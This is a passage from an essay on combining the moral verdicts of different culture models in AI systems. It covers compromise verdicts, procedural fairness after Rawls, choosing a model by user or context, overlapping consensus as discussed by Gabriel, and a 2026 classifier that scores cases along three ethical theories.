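Baum and Slavkovik describe several ways of keeping different values separate, using the example of a website deciding whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves public access and the historical record but harms her dignity. If a system counts the considerations in favour of each option, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If any serious objection is enough to rule an option out, both options are impermissible. If the values are ranked in a strict order of priority, the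 verdict depends entirely on whether dignity or history comes first.

People can still choose between values they call absolute. Those who say that nothing is worth a human life accept speed limits that let some people die so that others can travel faster. This suggests that many protected values are less absolute in practice than they sound, but it doesn't provide a common unit for comparing them. However a developer sets the system to trade one value against another, the result will seem wrong to some of the cultures it represents.

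### Compromises that nobody supports

Combining verdicts may also produce one that no culture holds. This matters little for a speed limit. If some people want 30 kilometres per hour and others want 50, a limit of 40 is sensible even if it was nobody's first choice. But on matters of principle, a compromise can be worse than either side's position. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a law that settled the dispute over abortion by banning it for women born in even years and allowing it for the rest. Each side would get half of what it wanted, but both would find the law absurd because no principle explains why a woman's birth year should matter.

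Other compromises on abortion have more support. Many countries allow abortion on request up to a certain week of pregnancy, and people defend that limit by citing fetal development. An aggregation rule that uses only scores can't distinguish between the two laws if the models score them alike, so someone has to check whether a compromise makes sense before it becomes an option.

Yaacov goes further, arguing that aggregation flattens the moral landscape and can't replace deliberation, because thinking about a hard case often changes one's understanding of it. He criticises the system by Dognin and colleagues, which combines answers based on five moral values, because the weights it learned from similar cases may no longer apply once deliberation has changed how one sees the situation. In that case, the system "misunderstood what it was scoring in the first place".

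Suppose two culture models disagree about a doctor who hides a terminal diagnosis from a patient. A few questions might reveal that the patient had asked not to hear bad news, and the models might then agree. Combining their first answers would have produced a compromise between two judgements made without that information.

Yaacov thinks that several conflicting positions can all be acceptable in one case because morality itself contains conflicting values, which distinguishes his view from relativism. On his view, one consults other cultures to find considerations that one's own may have missed, rather than to count votes. But deliberation doesn't always end in agreement, and his own framework finishes by weighing the remaining reasons. Baum notes that groups that deliberate can also fall into groupthink. A reasonable compromise would be to deliberate first and combine only the positions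 that still conflict.

### The case for combining anyway

These objections show that no combination is free of values, but a procedure can still treat everyone fairly. Giving each adult one vote expresses a belief in equality without favouring any candidate. Similarly, a rule can treat two cultures of equal size evenly, in the sense that swapping their views would swap the outcomes. One culture may still lose more often because fewer people share its opinions. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished between neutrality of aim, which a state can achieve by not setting out to favour any one outlook, and neutrality of effect, which he thought impossible. If "privileging no culture" means affecting all cultures equally, no arrangement could achieve it.

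Refusing to combine views also gives someone an advantage. Baum points out that when a developer builds one moral view into a system, only the people who chose that view have standing. If nobody deliberately chooses a view, the system still has a default, which for today's chatbots tends to be secular and individualistic. Baum accepts that combining people's views can at least reduce how far developers impose their own. Even this modest claim is enough reason to prefer a fair combination to one company's opinion when people need a shared decision.

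The defence has two limits. First, the procedure disadvantages from the start a culture whose members believe that religious authorities should settle moral questions, because it treats those authorities' judgement as one opinion among many. Second, a formula's fairness doesn't give a company the right to impose it. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on written principles. According to the research group MINT, they found that none of these methods sufficiently justifies controversial outputs as moral knowledge or gives them enough political legitimacy. Combined culture models would face the same criticism unless the people concerned had some part in approving the rule for combining them.

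### Alternatives to a joint verdict

Showing each culture's verdict separately avoids weighting the cultures or compromising between them, but it still privileges the cultures that have a model, the majority within each of them, and whoever gets to choose between the answers. For example, a husband who wants a divorce on his own terms could pick the verdict that suits him, and his wife would have to accept the result. It also doesn't help a machine that has to choose a single action.

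A system could instead choose one model according to context. Baum and Slavkovik defend this for personal devices with Amartya Sen's idea that some matters should be up to the individual. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want a phone that blocks nude images, and other people's opinions on nudity are irrelevant to that choice. Sen also proved that this kind of personal authority can conflict with unanimous preferences.

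The argument weakens when a decision affects other people. Baum discusses a driverless car that learns from its passengers whether to drive fast or save energy. One study he cites found that the car's programming can change its energy use per mile by 13 per cent. The pollution affects everyone else. Choosing the model by user therefore privileges users over bystanders, while choosing it by location privileges the local majority over immigrants and visitors.

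Another approach is to look for principles that everyone could accept. Rawls hoped that people with different religions and philosophies could support the same basic political principles, each for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. He also suggested choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if people didn't know their own position in society or their beliefs about the good life. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies both ideas to AI. He argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, and that this doesn't require establishing which morality is true.

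In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on a paper he wrote with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) criticises two common aims for AI: following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". Neither gives a system enough guidance on what to do when its actions affect several parties, and he thinks both have the wrong kind of justification. He wants developers to align AI with principles that come from fair processes and they can justify publicly. In an essay on justice, he adds that some AI systems must support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off.

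This approach privileges people who are willing to look for shared terms and treat others as equals. Similarly, Parekh objects when liberals tell minorities to accept liberal principles because they live in a liberal society, since the minorities are part of that society and aren't liberal. Rawls designed the overlapping consensus for citizens of one democracy and proposed a shorter list of human rights for relations between peoples. Principles that nearly everyone could accept would also leave many everyday questions open, such as how much adult children owe their parents. They could serve as a minimum standard for a set of culture models, but they couldn't replace the models on those questions.

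Finally, a system can describe moral disagreement in terms of ethical theories and leave cultures out. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, represent each case by three numbers, α for consequentialism, β for virtue ethics and γ for deontology, with

α + β + γ = 1

A case with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3 would involve mostly consequentialist reasoning, with some appeal to duty. The team divided the three theories into 15 narrower ones with an expert's help. They collected 450 cases, 30 for each narrower theory, mainly from people's accounts of their own situations on internet forums. Where they found too few, they had the language model DeepSeek write more. Their classifier reached 88.9 per cent accuracy.

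Users learn more about the reasons behind a judgement from these numbers than from a label such as "wrong". But the numbers also privilege the philosophers whose theories are on the list. The 15 theories include Confucian ethics and ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, but not Buddhist ethics. Aijaz and colleagues say that the list isn't exhaustive and that they could have chosen other theories. A user or designer still has to select a theory to get a final verdict, and people who share a theory can disagree in the ways that culture models are supposed to represent. For example, a devout Catholic and a devout Muslim may disagree about divorce even though both appeal to divine command, which is a single entry on the list.
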